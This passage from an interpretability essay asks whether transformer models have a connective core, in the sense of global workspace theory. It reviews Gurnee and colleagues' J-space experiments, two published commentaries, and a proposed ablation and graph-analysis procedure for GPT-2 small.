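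The team then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero and did the same to random sets of heads from the same layers. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for the random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

One task depended much more on the broadcast heads. The team added a concept's J-lens vector to the residual stream while the model processed the user's message, then asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all heads intact and in 9% with the broadcast heads removed. Removing random heads instead did not reduce the rate.

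This is good evidence that a small set of heads relays a particular kind of content. The random sets matched the broadcast heads in number and layer, but not in the size of their outputs to the residual stream, and the selection favours heads that transmit strongly. Matching the sets on output size and replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros would make the comparison stricter.

### How much of a core this establishes

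Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether many operations can use the same representation. They swapped one concept's representation for another's in prompts that asked for different facts, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Many operations can therefore use the same representation, but this doesn't hold equally for all content.

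Another experiment comes close to measuring $M_S$. The team used questions with an unstated intermediate step and represented that step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, without using the lens. They split this representation into a J-space part and a remainder, which holds most of the variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the team held the relevant J-space components at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect went through the J-space.

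Some of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the J-space's ten strongest components over a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected simple classification and reading tasks. This selectivity fits global workspace theory, in which routine processing stays outside the workspace. A test of causal necessity therefore has to include tasks that require combining information, because ordinary next-token prediction might show little damage.

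Whether the set has dense internal links remains untested. No experiment measured whether J-lens vectors, which are directions, influence each other more than other directions do. The broadcast heads are components, so one could compute the density of influence among them, but the team selected them by what they transmit and did not examine their connections to each other.

There is also no evidence of separate modules for a core to connect. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules. Finding a hub that serves many neurons is a weaker result than finding one that connects specialized modules that otherwise work separately.

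The study also does not show recurrence, in which a workspace sends its content back to the processes that supplied it. The team points out that a deep feedforward model can imitate a limited number of recurrent steps, and that the model receives its own output tokens as input. To test feedback through output tokens, one could alter the J-space at one token, let the model continue, and measure how much of the effect on early layers at later tokens disappears when the written tokens stay the same.

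The results on competition are mixed. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time across all workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the team told the model to think about two concepts while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same token, about as often as if they were independent. A concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared together. Where one was present, the other appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Shanahan's core admits one coalition at a time, and only the result for a concept and a sum resembles that.

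Gurnee and colleagues list further limits of the lens. It can only identify concepts that are single vocabulary items, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to each other. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The team doesn't know whether the early layers really lack content or the lens fails to detect it. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

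#### Two commentaries

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the study a landmark and see a resemblance between the wide connections of J-space directions and long-range broadcasting in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They wrote after several exchanges with the Anthropic team, which added experiments in response to their questions.

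Dehaene and Naccache objected, among other things, that the study had not shown ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of content into the workspace. The team then gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations varied in proportion to the blend, but from about the start of the workspace band they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to limited capacity but still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

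Two of their other objections bear directly on a connective core. Their theory predicts workspace neurons with long-distance connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions spread over ordinary units that also carry other content. They also find that self-sustaining recurrent activity is largely absent, although successive layers and tokens might partly substitute for it. They regard such implementation details as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, but the details matter for a connective core because it is a claim about how the parts connect.

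In Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long grade the evidence against three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, for example because they share mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace, which integrates specialist modules and sends the same information to all of them. They find strong evidence for the first claim but want more before accepting the other two. A transformer has a connective core only if something close to the third claim is true.

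### Is the residual stream already the core?

One might object that there is nothing to look for, because the residual stream gives every transformer a connective core by design, even one with random weights. The stream is central, every layer reads from it and writes to it, and the model can't work without it.

The stream has several properties of a core, but unlike Shanahan's core it excludes nothing. It carries whatever any component adds, including the 90% or more of the variance that lies outside the J-space. It resembles the brain's wiring as a whole more than the few regions where that wiring converges. If a shared channel were enough to count as a core, every transformer would have one to the same degree, and the claim would not describe anything a particular model had learned.

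The objection also omits part of the architecture: each token position has its own stream, and only attention heads connect these streams. A few heads could therefore be a bottleneck for communication across a text, and the results on broadcast heads are most relevant to this kind of communication.

Still, the objection weakens one reason to expect a core. Hubs save wiring in a brain, but a transformer component can access the output of all earlier components by reading the residual stream once, so hub components would provide no similar saving. A shared format might be useful for another reason: Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it would let the model write an intermediate result once and have many later processes read it. That is a reason to expect a common set of directions, but not a densely linked set of heads or MLP layers.

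### What each kind of graph can test

The table assumes a suitable null model and asks whether each graph could provide evidence for each part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Weight graph | Activation-correlation graph | Attention graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense links | Partly: shows how strongly members could influence each other | No: members may only behave alike | No: nodes are token positions | Yes, for the inputs tested |
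| Centrality | No: shows possible routes but not their use | No | Partly: shows routes between positions but not their content | Yes, if one holds the set fixed and measures what still gets through |
| Wide reading and writing | Partly: shows which components could read or write | No | Partly: shows which positions a head reads from | Yes, if incoming and outgoing edges stay separate |
| General use | No: the graph is the same for every task | Partly: shows whether the same pattern recurs | Partly: shows whether a head behaves alike across texts | Yes, with graphs from many tasks |
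| Causal need | No | No | No | Partly: predicts the damage, which an ablation must confirm |

Attribution graphs work best for this test, but only if they include attention heads as nodes and are not pruned towards a single output token. The low bridge scores of important heads and the synergistic core cannot settle whether a transformer has a connective core, because both come from similarities in activity and so have the limits listed in the correlation column.

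### A procedure

A full test is feasible for a model the size of GPT-2 small. Researchers should fix each choice before looking at the results.

1. **Nodes.** Use whole attention heads and MLP layers, which keep their identity when the stream rotates. GPT-2 small has 156 of them. A claim about directions, like the one about the J-space, needs its own test.

2. **Edges.** Replace one component's output with its output on another text, and record the change in every later component. To get direct effects, let each later component see the altered stream but keep its response from reaching the others. One pass per source then gives all of that source's direct effects. A second pass, with nothing held fixed, gives the total effects. For 1,000 examples this takes about 312,000 passes. Use text pairs that differ in more than one word.

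3. **Density sweep.** The 156 components have 11,298 permitted direct edges. Keep the strongest 30%, 10%, 3% and 1%, but no fewer, because 0.1% would leave only 11 edges. At each density, search for the set with the highest compact knotty-centrality, and also record the unthresholded influence among its members. A set that appears at only one density is a weak candidate.

4. **Null model.** Shuffle the effects among components of the same type within each pair of layers, apply the same thresholds, and repeat the whole search on every shuffled copy. The search always returns its best set, so comparing that set with a random set of nodes would make almost any graph appear to have a core. To test whether links among the members exceed what their degrees predict, use random acyclic graphs that keep the layers. Run the full procedure on several untrained models too.

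5. **Held-out inputs.** Choose the members on one group of tasks and measure them on another, with different wordings and different kinds of answer. The individual edges need not stay the same, but the members should keep their wide reading and writing.

6. **Matched ablation.** Compare the candidate with at least 99 other sets that have the same number of components of each type in each layer and write vectors of similar size. With 99 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Replace the outputs with those from other texts at the same positions, not with zeros. Measure the damage on tasks that combine several pieces of information and on tasks that don't. Then hold each set fixed and compute $M_S$ for pairs of components outside it.

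The last step can separate explanations that look the same in a graph. If the candidate carries no more influence than the matched sets, it is a dense cluster that looks like a core because of its position. If removing it ruins the output but other components still influence each other as before, the model uses it for something other than connecting them, such as producing the final answer.
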